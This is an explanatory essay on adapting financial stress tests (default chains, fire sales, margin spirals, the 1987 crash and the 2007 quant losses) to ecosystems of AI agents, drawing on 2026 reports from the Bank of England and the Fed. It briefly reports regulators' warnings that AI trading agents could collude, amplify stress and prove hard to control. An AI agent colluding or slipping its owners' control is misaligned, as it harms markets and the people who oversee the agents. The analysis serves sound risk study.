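# Stress testing ecosystems of AI agents with methods from finance

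## How a financial system is stress tested, and why AI agents raise the same question

A stress test estimates what a severe hypothetical shock would do to an institution or a whole system. Central banks use stress tests to check whether banks could keep lending through a deep recession. They also try to work out how banks, funds and insurers would make a shock worse for one another by reacting to it. Officials now ask whether the same methods can cover AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as placing orders, sending messages or running code, rather than only producing text. In both cases, the worry is that each participant may behave sensibly on its own terms and their combined actions may still cause a crash.

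### A small balance sheet

An investor's assets are what it owns, its debt is what it owes, and its equity is the difference. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund that often borrows heavily. One with £100 million of government bonds and £90 million of debt has £10 million of equity, so its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, is 10. If the bonds lose 4% of their value, the fund loses £4 million, or 40% of its equity. A 10% fall would leave it with no equity.

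Funds like this one often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repo. The fund sells bonds to a lender for cash and promises to buy them back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short loan with the bonds as collateral. The lender protects itself by lending less than the bonds are worth, say £90 for every £100. After the 4% fall, the bonds are worth £96 million and support a loan of only £86.4 million, so the lender makes a margin call, which is a demand that the fund cover the £3.6 million shortfall with cash or more collateral.

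If the fund has no spare cash to pay the £3.6 million, it must sell £36 million of bonds, more than a third of its holding. Each £1 of bonds sold repays £1 of debt but also reduces the fund's borrowing capacity by 90p, so the gap closes by only 10p.

| £ million | At the start | After bonds fall 4% | After the fund sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 96 | 60 |
| Debt | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Equity | 10 | 6 | 6 |
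| Leverage | 10 | 16 | 10 |

This calculation assumes that the fund can sell £36 million of bonds without moving the price. One fund may be able to, but when many funds sell the same bonds, the price falls and triggers new margin calls.

A milder episode occurred in the market for UK government bonds, or gilts, in early 2026. After war broke out with Iran, some hedge funds unwound positions that many of them shared. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that together they cut their net gilt repo borrowing by £19 billion, or 21%, to £74 billion. By July the Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the financial system as a whole for the Bank, had concluded that this selling amplified the moves in gilt yields, though the market kept working (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026).

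### From one bank to the system

To test a single bank, a supervisor writes a scenario, such as unemployment doubling and house prices falling by a third. The supervisor then compares the equity the bank would have left, after losses on its loans and securities, with a required minimum. Losses caused directly by the scenario are first-round effects, and further losses caused by institutions' reactions are second-round effects. In the example above, the fund's £4 million loss is a first-round effect. Any price fall caused by its £36 million sale is a second-round effect, which mostly hurts other holders of the bonds.

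Testing banks one at a time can miss this. Ten banks may each plan to survive a scenario by selling the same bonds, and each may pass its test by assuming that someone else will buy them. A system-wide stress test covers several kinds of institution and their reactions to one another. Such tests are fairly new. The Bank of England's current exercise, on private markets, is only the UK's second, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The article also lists AI as a possible subject for the next exercise, though no decision had been made.

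The effect of the reactions depends on the feedback gain, which is the size of each round of losses divided by the one before. Suppose the first round costs £4 million and the gain stays at 0.5. The later rounds cost £2 million, £1 million and so on, and the total comes to £8 million. In general, a first loss *L* with a constant gain *g* below one adds up to *L*/(1 − *g*). At a gain of 0.9 the total is £40 million, and at 0.95 it is £80 million, so as the gain nears one and the danger grows, a small error in measuring the gain causes a very large error in the total. If the gain is above one, the losses grow with each round until something stops them, such as a central bank stepping in to buy. Real gains do not stay constant; they tend to change as buyers run out of money or sellers run out of bonds.

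Distress travels between institutions by three routes:

- Direct claims. Bank A cannot repay Bank B, and B takes the loss.
- Common exposures. Many institutions depend on the same asset, supplier or model, so one fault hits all of them together. The asset need not be financial. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted firms across many industries in 2024.
- Behaviour or information. Depositors at Bank C, which has lent nothing to A, hear of A's trouble and withdraw their money anyway.

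A real crisis usually mixes them, and the choice of model decides which of them a test can pick up.

A network model takes as its input a list of institutions with their balance sheets, a map of who owes what to whom (or who holds which assets), a shock, and a rule for passing losses along the links. It calculates who fails, in what order, and how much the system loses. It suits direct claims and common exposures, but it is hard to represent people changing their minds as links. An agent-based model takes as its input a population of simulated actors, rules for what each does in each situation, and a mechanism, such as a market, that turns their actions into prices. These "agents" are usually a few lines of code and need not involve AI. The modeller runs the model many times to produce a range of possible histories, which show how often prices crash, how far, and after what. This approach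 is more flexible, but its results depend on behavioural rules, which are much harder to measure than debts.

### AI agents as participants

An agent ecosystem is a set of many AI agents, usually with different owners, that affect one another through messages, markets or shared services. In payments, for example, a shopper's agent compares offers, a merchant's agent quotes a price, and a payment firm's software checks the order. So far people have mostly kept the last step for themselves, but *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) describes how technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate it, so that a customer could just tell an agent to refill the fridge. In software work, different agents already write, review and install code, and all of them may draw on the same code libraries and cloud services as agents at other companies.

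The three routes have counterparts among AI agents. An agent that relies on another agent's wrong answer resembles a bank whose debtor doesn't repay. Agents built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model used in many products, have a common exposure to its faults. Agents that watch the same prices or read one another's messages can all change course at once, which economists call herding when investors do it. But agents' errors are harder to measure than bank losses. Those losses are counted in pounds, and a balance sheet records how large a loss the bank can absorb, whereas an error in a message has no natural unit, and nobody publishes how much error an agent can take before it passes the error on.

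How far finance has already become such an ecosystem is partly a matter of counting. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets and consumer regulator, published their fourth survey of AI use on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey with its questions on agents, and 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. What the agents may do varies a great deal:

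| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Office productivity and coding agents were the most common. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

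These numbers support the view that autonomous trading by AI agents is still rare, but they are shares of firms, not of money. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms, and it matters whether those are small brokers or large dealers. The survey also points to an exposure that firms share whether or not agents trade. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they use, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网.

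There is less evidence from outside the UK. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI. Their supervisors were well behind, with 48% of 130 regulatory authorities still exploring AI or not engaged with it at all, according to Retail Banker International.

### How the question reached regulators

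In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. He named herding as a possible risk, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and recommended that the Bank and the FCA conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under direct oversight.

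The Bank replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge of waiting and agreed that stress testing was a valuable tool. She described three pieces of work. Bank staff were analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core markets, to inform the Bank's wider stress tests. They were adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. They were also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents would herd and so make a stress worse.

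This is a lot of work, but it is not quite what the Committee asked for. Firms become ready by rehearsing their own responses. A central bank may learn a lot about herding by simulating artificial traders without any trading desk learning how it would cope.

The Bank of England's case for going slowly was that its Financial Policy Committee, at its March meeting, had found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, underwriting or trading. Firms had held back partly because they thought the systems too unpredictable. The same Bank record also contains the best argument for looking at the whole system. A firm that deploys an agent weighs its own gains and losses, but has little reason to consider the harm to others if the market becomes more prone to sharp moves. Choices that make sense for each firm can therefore leave all of them worse off. The committee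 asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and markets.

Breeden's speech in June, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, went further than her letter. If agents respond alike to the same triggers, she argued, regulators must ask not only whether each firm uses its models well but also whether the system can observe and contain what the agents do together. She proposed building on the Bank's existing exercises, in which participants respond over several rounds as they learn of each other's actions. She also mentioned experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank (Project Logos) on which features of an agent's design drive herding. Her list of possible remedies included market-wide "kill switches" and agents whose objectives include public policy goals. She doubted that a human could realistically approve every action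 an agent takes.

By autumn the warnings had become more specific. Hall, who had seen no systemic risk a year earlier, now said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Four days later, on 16 November, the US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that agents acting for savers might move money faster than a bank can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr also feared that a bank might be unable to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent, as Coglianese (2026) reported in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

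The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, widened the concern beyond trading. It cited recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control. The Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. But according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it thought that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one worked as its owner intended. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss this risk.

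The arguments so far are about what could happen. Whether a stress test can provide firmer evidence depends on what the method predicted, what it missed and what data it needed. These questions apply equally to a model of bank defaults and a simulation of AI traders. A prediction counts for more if the modeller made it before the event. A miss may come from a link that nobody mapped, a reaction that nobody expected or a shock that nobody thought to try, and each needs a different fix. The Bank could quantify the hedge funds' retreat from gilts within weeks because it collects data on repo borrowing. The closest equivalent for AI agents in UK finance is a survey that firms fill in every two years.

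## Chains of default between banks

An unpaid debt is the easiest of the routes between institutions to calculate, because lender and borrower both have a record of the amount. The standard method comes from Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

pᵢ = min(owedᵢ, outside assetsᵢ + payments receivedᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the total that bank *i* pays, and its outside assets are everything it owns, such as cash and mortgages, except claims on other banks in the network. A bank that cannot pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to their claims, and its owners get nothing.

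Suppose bank A owes bank B £100 million but has only £60 million. B has £10 million of its own and owes bank C £80 million. C has £20 million of its own and owes its depositors £85 million. A pays B £60 million, and B pays all of its £70 million to C. C then has £90 million, so it pays its depositors in full and keeps £5 million. If A had paid in full, B would have had £30 million of equity and C £15 million. B's owners therefore lose all of their £30 million and C's owners lose £10 million. Because their equity absorbs these losses, the shortfall shrinks from £40 million at A to £10 million at B and zero at C.

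In a simple chain, we can work out each bank's payments in order, starting with A. Real banks lend in circles, so what A can pay may depend on what B pays, and vice versa. Suppose B also owes A £20 million. If B pays that in full, A has £80 million and pays it all to B. But B then has only £90 million to cover debts of £100 million, so it can pay only 90% of each debt. A therefore gets £18 million from B and can pay only £78 million. Repeating the calculation lowers the payments by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle at £77.5 million from A and £87.5 million from B across all its debts. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

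### How losses can grow along the chain

This model assumes full recovery, meaning that default itself costs nothing, so a default only passes losses on. The £40 million that A fails to pay equals the combined loss of the owners of B and C. The new shortfalls in each round cannot add up to more than those of the round before, so the feedback gain is at most one, and any equity along the way lowers it. Many later models drop the assumption of full recovery, as *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) notes.

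Real bankruptcies involve legal fees, delays and disruption. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, represent these costs by assuming that every £1 of shortfall destroys a further fixed amount. At 50p, which they consider a large figure, the example turns out quite differently:

| £ million | Default costs nothing | Each £1 of shortfall destroys another 50p |
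|---|---|---|
| A pays B (owes 100) | 60 | 40 |
| B pays C (owes 80) | 70 | 35 |
| C pays depositors (owes 85) | 85 | 40 |
| Loss to the owners of B and C | 40 | 45 |
| Loss to depositors | 0 | 45 |

C now fails as well, and the total loss rises from £40 million to £90 million, although every bank started with the same balance sheet.

Bankruptcy costs can also give the model more than one solution (Rogers and Veraart, 2013, as described in *Contagion in financial systems*, 2017). For example, two banks that owe each other money may both survive if both pay, but both fail if neither does. The modeller then has to choose whether to report the best case, the worst case or both.

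These costs start only when a bank fails. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, a bank passes no losses to its creditors until then, however weak it has become. In practice, lenders often mark down a loan as soon as the borrower weakens. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced the DebtRank method, which models how this early distress spreads through a network. In the version from a later paper, also titled *DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015), a lender reduces the value of its claim by the same percentage as the borrower's equity has fallen.

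If A in the original chain is sound but B loses £6 million on its own assets, B loses 20% of its equity, so C writes 20% off its £80 million claim on B. This costs C £16 million, which is more than its whole equity. C has failed on paper even though B can still repay its debt in full. Early write-downs can therefore make a loss grow, but the rule is harsh, because few lenders would write off a fifth of a loan to a borrower that still had £24 million of equity.

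When banks lend to each other in a circle, write-downs spread back to the bank where the losses began. Suppose two banks have each lent the other an amount equal to half their own equity. If one loses 10% of its equity, the other loses 5%, then the first loses another 2.5%, and the losses die out. If each has instead lent twice its equity, the 10% loss leads to losses of 20% and then 40%, until one of them fails. For a whole network, Bardoscia and colleagues use as the feedback gain the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that lists each loan between banks as a multiple of the lender's equity. If this eigenvalue is above one, even a small shock grows until at least one bank defaults.

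The method was applied to 183 listed European banks for 2008 to 2013. When every bank's outside assets lost 0.5% of their value, the network multiplied the loss by about three in normal times and six during the crisis.

### Simulations of real banking systems

By late 2009 researchers had run more than 15 studies of default chains on data from national banking systems. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviewed them for signs that one bank's failure could bring down others. Most of the studies simulated a single bank failing without warning and added up the assets of the banks that failed as a result.

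The worst results were for Germany and the Netherlands, where contagion destroyed banks holding about three quarters of all banking assets. Upper considered both scenarios impossible in practice. The Dutch scenario treated all European banks outside the Netherlands as a single bank that failed; when a Dutch bank failed instead, contagion reached at most 7% of assets. The German scenario left out guarantees from the state and from other banks; including them cut the worst case to 15%. The worst cases for Belgium, Italy and the UK were between 16% and 20%, and there was little contagion in studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland.

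The results depended heavily on assumptions about the debts. When the researchers let German banks cancel out what they owed one another, the worst case without guarantees fell from 76% of assets to less than 10%. Most studies also had to guess how much creditors would recover, and past failures offered little guidance because recoveries varied widely. Creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their money by 1999. Creditors of the international bank BCCI at first expected to lose almost everything but eventually got back about half.

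Upper concluded that default chains were probably rare but could be severe. He knew of no bank that had ever failed because of losses on loans to other banks. This is weaker evidence that chains are rare than it seems, because governments tend to bail out failing banks. In one sample of 104 bank failures, almost three quarters involved a bailout.

Glasserman and Young reached a similar view without needing to know who had lent to whom. They compared a banking system with an imaginary one in which each bank kept its equity but owed other banks nothing. Suppose each bank has a probability of at most δ of failing through its own losses, and owes at most a share β of its debts to other financial institutions. For a wide range of shocks, the links between banks then raise expected losses by a fraction of at most δ/(1 − β). Using data from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test, they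 estimated the highest β at 0.43. With δ at 1%, the links add at most 1.75% to expected losses, or 4.2% if each £1 of shortfall destroys another 50p.

This is strong evidence against treating simple default chains as the main danger. The bound holds for any pattern of loans, and even when one shock hits many banks. But it applies to the average loss over all possible shocks, and a small rise in that average can still include a very rare collapse. The bound becomes useless as β approaches one, when banks borrow almost entirely from one another.

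### Filling in the missing loans

Simulating a particular default chain requires data on individual loans, which researchers often lack. Balance sheets usually give only each bank's total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them. For 100 banks, researchers must estimate 9,900 possible loans from 200 totals. They usually use maximum entropy, which assumes that every bank spreads its lending as evenly as the totals allow.

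Spreading the same loans across more borrowers can reduce or increase the number of banks that fail. Suppose banks P and Q have each lent £10 million, and banks R and S have each borrowed £10 million. In a concentrated pattern, P lends only to R and Q lends only to S. In an even pattern, P and Q each lend £5 million to both R and S. Then R fails and repays nothing. If P and Q have £7 million of equity each, P fails under the concentrated pattern and neither fails under the even one. If they have £4 million each, only P fails under the concentrated pattern, but both fail under the even one.

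Upper expected the same bias in real data, where assuming that banks spread their loans evenly should make contagion look less likely than it is, but more severe when it happens. Italian banks reported their actual loans, so the estimates could be checked against them. The estimated network understated contagion when creditors recovered most of their money and overstated it when they recovered little. In the Netherlands, though, assuming an even spread understated contagion compared with using reported loans.

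Some researchers instead inferred loans from payment records. They looked for a round sum that went from one bank to another and came back the next day with interest. In Denmark, the loans they inferred matched the banks' own reports on the days researchers checked. Some American banks pay the interest separately, so the method misses their loans. It has also worked only for very short loans, which may be why studies based on it found little contagion.

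Another approach is to generate many networks, any of which could be the real one. Bardoscia and colleagues generated 100 for each year. In *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks*, system-wide contagion was negligible in the vast majority of the networks. The few networks where it was not negligible matter more for a stress test, because a supervisor who lacks data on the actual loans cannot rule them out.

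### Robust yet fragile

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) used random networks to find out how the number of links between banks affects contagion. Each of its 1,000 simulated banks had lent 20% of its assets to other banks and had equity worth 4% of its assets. Banks that failed repaid nothing. If one borrower failed, a bank that had lent equally to four others would lose 5% of its assets and so fail too, while a bank that had lent equally to ten would lose 2% and survive.

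For each average number of links per bank, the simulation drew 1,000 networks, made one random bank fail in each, and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed. With very few links, failures had few paths to spread along. Contagion was most common at three to four links per bank, occurring in about 80% of the draws. Above eight links, it occurred in at most five of the 1,000 draws, but each time it did, every bank failed.

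Densely linked banking networks can be "robust-yet-fragile". Extra links divide a loss among more lenders, so most failures don't spread. But if a failure hits a cluster of weaker banks, several may fail together, and the same links then expose stronger banks to many losses at once. A bank with ten borrowers, for example, might survive one default but not three. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) similarly found in theory that spreading debts widely protects banks against small shocks, but beyond a certain point helps large shocks spread.

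A banking system's record of surviving shocks is poor evidence of its safety, because in the simulation two failures of the same size could have completely different results depending on where they struck. Gai and Kapadia gave this warning in March 2008, six months before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In a later version, Gai and Kapadia (2010) applied it to the calm before 2007. They deserve credit for the warning, but they predicted a general property of banking systems without saying when or where a crisis would occur, and the crisis spread mainly through channels other than the unpaid loans in their model.

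### What the models missed in 2008

According to Upper, no major institution failed because of what Lehman owed it, though massive government support may have prevented such failures. Much of the damage came from fear: banks did not know how much others stood to lose on Lehman, or on the next bank to fail, and the financial system seized up. Losses on Lehman's debt also started a run on money market funds, which many investors treat much like bank deposits. None of the simulations had included these funds.

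Early write-downs mattered too. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that about two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in the crisis came from falls in market value and only about a third from actual defaults (cited in Glasserman and Young). This supports DebtRank's main idea, though not necessarily its exact rule for write-downs.

Economists had already described several of these mechanisms. The simulations left them out largely because the simulated banks did nothing while their borrowers got into trouble. Real lenders cut credit lines and refuse to renew loans, which protects them but can cause the borrower to fail. The cost of insuring Lehman's debt rose for months before the bank failed, and Lehman found it increasingly hard to borrow.

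One of the Swiss studies in Upper's review shows how much such reactions matter. When all the banks called in their loans to one another at once, banks with almost 90% of the system's assets ran out of cash, while banks with just under 5% of the assets became insolvent. A test that looked only for insolvency would have made this system seem fairly safe.

Upper doubted that even improved models would have predicted the crisis. He wanted future models to include banks' behaviour and fire sales, and to test shocks that hit many banks together. He still thought the existing models could help find banks whose failure would be dangerous, because some of the same banks turned up in his own work on Germany however he set up the model. Better records of who owed what to whom might also have reduced the panic over Lehman, even without a correct forecast.

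### Unpaid debts and wrong results

When one AI agent relies on another for a result, a missing or wrong result resembles an unpaid debt between banks. Suppose one agent tests software and another releases it to customers. If the test results never arrive, the second agent can wait, run the tests itself or ask someone else. Spare time and alternative sources cushion it against the failure, as equity cushions a bank against losses. If the results are wrong, the second agent may not notice and may release faulty software, so these safeguards help only if something prompts it to check.

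The larger difference is that a wrong result can be copied without limit, whereas a bank's lenders cannot lose more in total than it owes them. If a bank owes ten lenders £10 million each and pays 60p in the pound, they lose £40 million between them. If it owed the same £100 million to a thousand lenders, they would still lose £40 million in total. But an agent that sends a wrong price to a thousand others gives each of them the whole error. Glasserman and Young's bound relies on the shares of a bank's debt adding up to no more than one. Copied results have no such limit, so the finding that links between banks add little to losses does not automatically apply to agents.

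Whether errors spread depends on how many agents use each result and how often they catch mistakes. Suppose ten agents use each result, and each agent that misses an error passes on a wrong result of its own. If they catch 95% of errors, each wrong result leads to an average of 0.5 new ones, and the errors die out. If they catch 85%, the average is 1.5, and the errors multiply.

Extra links may not protect agents in the way they protect banks. Gai and Kapadia point out that in models of disease, more contacts only mean more ways to catch it, whereas a bank with more borrowers has less at stake with each. An agent that compares answers from several independent sources is like the bank, but if it needs every input to be right, each new source is another way to go wrong. Copying can help with repairs, however, because a correction can reach every agent that used the wrong result if someone recorded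 which agents used it.

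## Fire sales and margin spirals

Two banks that have never lent to each other can still cause each other losses if they own the same asset. When one has to sell in a hurry, known as a fire sale, the price falls and the other takes a loss. *Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) showed how to estimate these losses from balance sheets.

In their model, a bank that loses equity in a price fall sells assets to return to its target leverage, much as the hedge fund sold bonds to meet its margin call. If there are few buyers, these sales lower the price again. Every other holder of the assets then loses money, including banks that escaped the original shock, and those banks may have to sell too.

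### Working out the feedback gain

Suppose ten banks each hold £100 million of the same bond, funded by £90 million of debt and £10 million of equity, and each aims for a leverage of 10. If the price falls by 1%, each bank loses £1 million, leaving £9 million of equity. That equity can support only £90 million of bonds, so each bank sells £9 million of its remaining £99 million. If every £1 million sold lowers the price by 0.01%, the ten banks' combined sales of £90 million lower it by another 0.9%. The feedback gain is 0.9, and the original 1% fall grows to 1%/(1 − 0.9), or 10%.

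When all the banks hold one asset and have the same leverage, the formula is:

gain = total holdings × (leverage − 1) × price impact

Price impact is the fraction by which the price falls for each £1 million sold. Here the gain is 1,000 × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.9. Halving the leverage cuts it to 0.4. Doubling the market's depth instead, meaning the amount that can be sold for a given fall in price, cuts it to 0.45.

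| | Gain in first round | Total price fall if the gain stays constant | Total price fall recalculated each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage of 10 | 0.9 | 10% | 4.1% |
| Leverage of 5 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Leverage of 10, market twice as deep | 0.45 | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The last column is lower because each round of sales leaves the banks with fewer bonds to sell. In the first row, the gain drops from 0.9 to 0.81 in the next round and keeps falling. The simple formula works well when the gain is small, but at 0.9 its result is more than twice what it should be.

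It can also be wrong in the other direction, because buyers run out of money. Suppose the first round of sales uses half of the market's depth, so that each further £1 million sold lowers the price by 0.02%. The gain in the next round is then 1.62. The price ends about 14% lower, and each bank loses about four fifths of its equity. The banks and the first shock are the same as before, so the whole difference comes from market depth, which is the hardest of these numbers to measure.

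Banks may also ignore small losses and sell only when they reach a limit. *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019), which cites Cont and Schaanning on this mechanism, identifies regulatory limits on capital and leverage as an important cause of fire sales. If the ten banks sell only when their leverage passes 12, a 1% fall in price raises their leverage to 11 and nobody sells. A 3% fall raises it to almost 14, and each bank must sell £13 million of bonds to get back to 12. After that, each further £1 of losses forces £11 of sales. A stress test with only the 1% shock would show no second-round effects.

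The choice between these two selling rules strongly affects a simulation's results. *Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018) used a leverage limit of 33 in its moderate scenario. In its extreme scenario, banks returned to their original leverage, a rule the paper considered harsher than real behaviour. *The Effects of Leverage Requirements and Fire Sales on Financial Contagion* (2015) found in its own simulation that allowing higher leverage led to fewer fire sales once a shock had begun. This is compatible with the table above, because low leverage before a shock reduces the gain, but a strict limit during the shock forces banks to sell.

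### Margin spirals

A lender can force a trader to sell by raising the margin, even if the price has not moved. The margin is the part of an asset's price that a trader cannot borrow. At a margin of 10%, a trader with £10 million can hold £100 million of bonds. If the lender raises the margin to 12.5%, the trader can hold only £80 million, and must find more money or sell £20 million of bonds.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models the link between how easily traders can borrow and how easily anyone can buy or sell, and describes two spirals. The loss spiral is the cycle of losses and forced sales in the ten-bank example. In the margin spiral, losses leave traders with less money to buy what others are selling. Trading becomes harder and prices swing more, so lenders demand higher margins, which force traders to sell more.

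The two spirals are much stronger together. After a 1% fall in price, each of the ten banks has £9 million of equity. If lenders also raise the margin from 10% to 12.5%, that equity supports only £72 million of bonds, and each bank has to sell £27 million instead of £9 million. The price then falls by another 2.7%, so the gain is 2.7.

Each lender is acting sensibly, since a more volatile bond is worse collateral. A lender who knew that forced selling had caused the fall, and that the price would recover, could safely lend more against the bond. But during a crisis, it is hard to tell whether forced selling or bad news caused the fall. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a tiny further loss of traders' funds can also abruptly take a market from easy trading to hardly any. Trading can be smooth until that point, so there is little warning.

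### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day fall on record, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors followed a computer model, moving from shares into cash as prices fell and back as prices rose. These investors usually sold index futures, contracts on the future value of a share index, because this was cheaper than selling the shares themselves. A rule of selling after a fall can create the same feedback as leverage, even when the strategy, like this one, does not depend on debt.

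Two months earlier, *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) had described the danger by comparing portfolio insurance with a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. When many investors want protection, put options become expensive. The high price discourages some of them, and other investors can infer from it that there will be bargains, so they keep cash ready. Portfolio insurance has no such price, so in Grossman's model potential buyers must decide how much cash to set aside before they know how many investors are following the selling rule. If they guess too low, prices fall further than they would have with traded options.

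On 12 October 1987, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported fears that portfolio insurance could "snowball into a stunning rout for stocks", as Carlson (2007) recounts in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. Like the earlier warning, this one described the mechanism but gave no date.

Shares fell by more than 9% that week, after a bad trade report and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. By the weekend, portfolio insurers had a backlog of sales, and other institutions tried to sell before them. On Monday 19 October the insurers made about 40% of all futures sales, excluding those by market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell). Futures on the S&P 500 index fell by 29%, while the index itself fell by about 20%. Traders who profit from such gaps would normally buy the cheaper futures and sell the shares, which pushes share prices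 down too.

Margin calls at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were about ten times their usual size. The exchange collected money from the losers well before it paid the winners, so cash drained from the market even though gains and losses balanced. Banks had to lend enough to fill the gap. Citicorp's chairman said that its loans to securities firms, normally $200–400 million, had jumped to $1.4 billion on 20 October after a call from the president of the New York Fed. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the exchange's margin requirements also rose in the days after the crash, as their theory predicts.

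Regulators disagreed about how much portfolio insurance had mattered. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought it had made selling faster and more concentrated and had scared off buyers who could not tell how much more selling was coming. The acting head of the futures regulator said trading records did not fit the theory of a cascade between futures and shares, which *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) called perhaps the most widely held explanation. Investors surveyed by the economist Robert Shiller said they had reacted more to the falling prices than to any news. There is strong evidence that portfolio insurers were very large sellers, but weaker evidence that the crash would not have happened without them.

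A stress test in September 1987 would have had to include the amount of money managed under the rule, which nobody knew. Likewise, nobody would know how many AI trading agents had similar instructions unless someone counted them.

### August 2007

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% within days. These "quant" funds used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. The two sides were meant to cancel out any general rise or fall in the market, and market movements were not unusual on the first two days of heavy losses.

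Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Without any borrowing, it earned these returns:

| August 2007 | Daily return |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
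| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |

A fund that kept its positions for the whole week would have lost only 0.43%. But a fund with four times leverage would have lost about 27% from Tuesday to Thursday, and if it cut its positions to survive, it would have missed much of the recovery. Many real funds cut their positions during the week.

The recovery suggests forced selling, because there would have been no reason for prices to bounce back if bad news about the companies had caused the fall. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had sold its shares quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on investments hit by the trouble in American mortgages. Other funds had used similar models to choose similar shares, so they lost money too, and some then sold in turn. Their similar methods gave the funds a common exposure, even though each held a diversified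 portfolio of hundreds of shares.

The danger had grown as the strategy became popular. Its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds needed more leverage to earn what their investors expected. Studying the last big hedge fund crisis would not have revealed the danger, because Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

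Khandani and Lo (2011) later used data on individual trades to trace the main sale to the morning of Monday 6 August, with a smaller one on 1 August. They also found signs that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August. Market depth therefore shrank just as the funds needed buyers, so an estimate of depth from calmer weeks would have been too high.

Some academics had warned that hedge funds posed a growing risk to the financial system, but Khandani and Lo knew of no timely forecast of when or how a shock would come. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the losses and recovery of August 2007 with the price path from a model that Brunnermeier and Pedersen published in 2005. They deserve some credit for describing such a rush beforehand, but the comparison with what happened came afterwards.

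### An index of fire-sale risk

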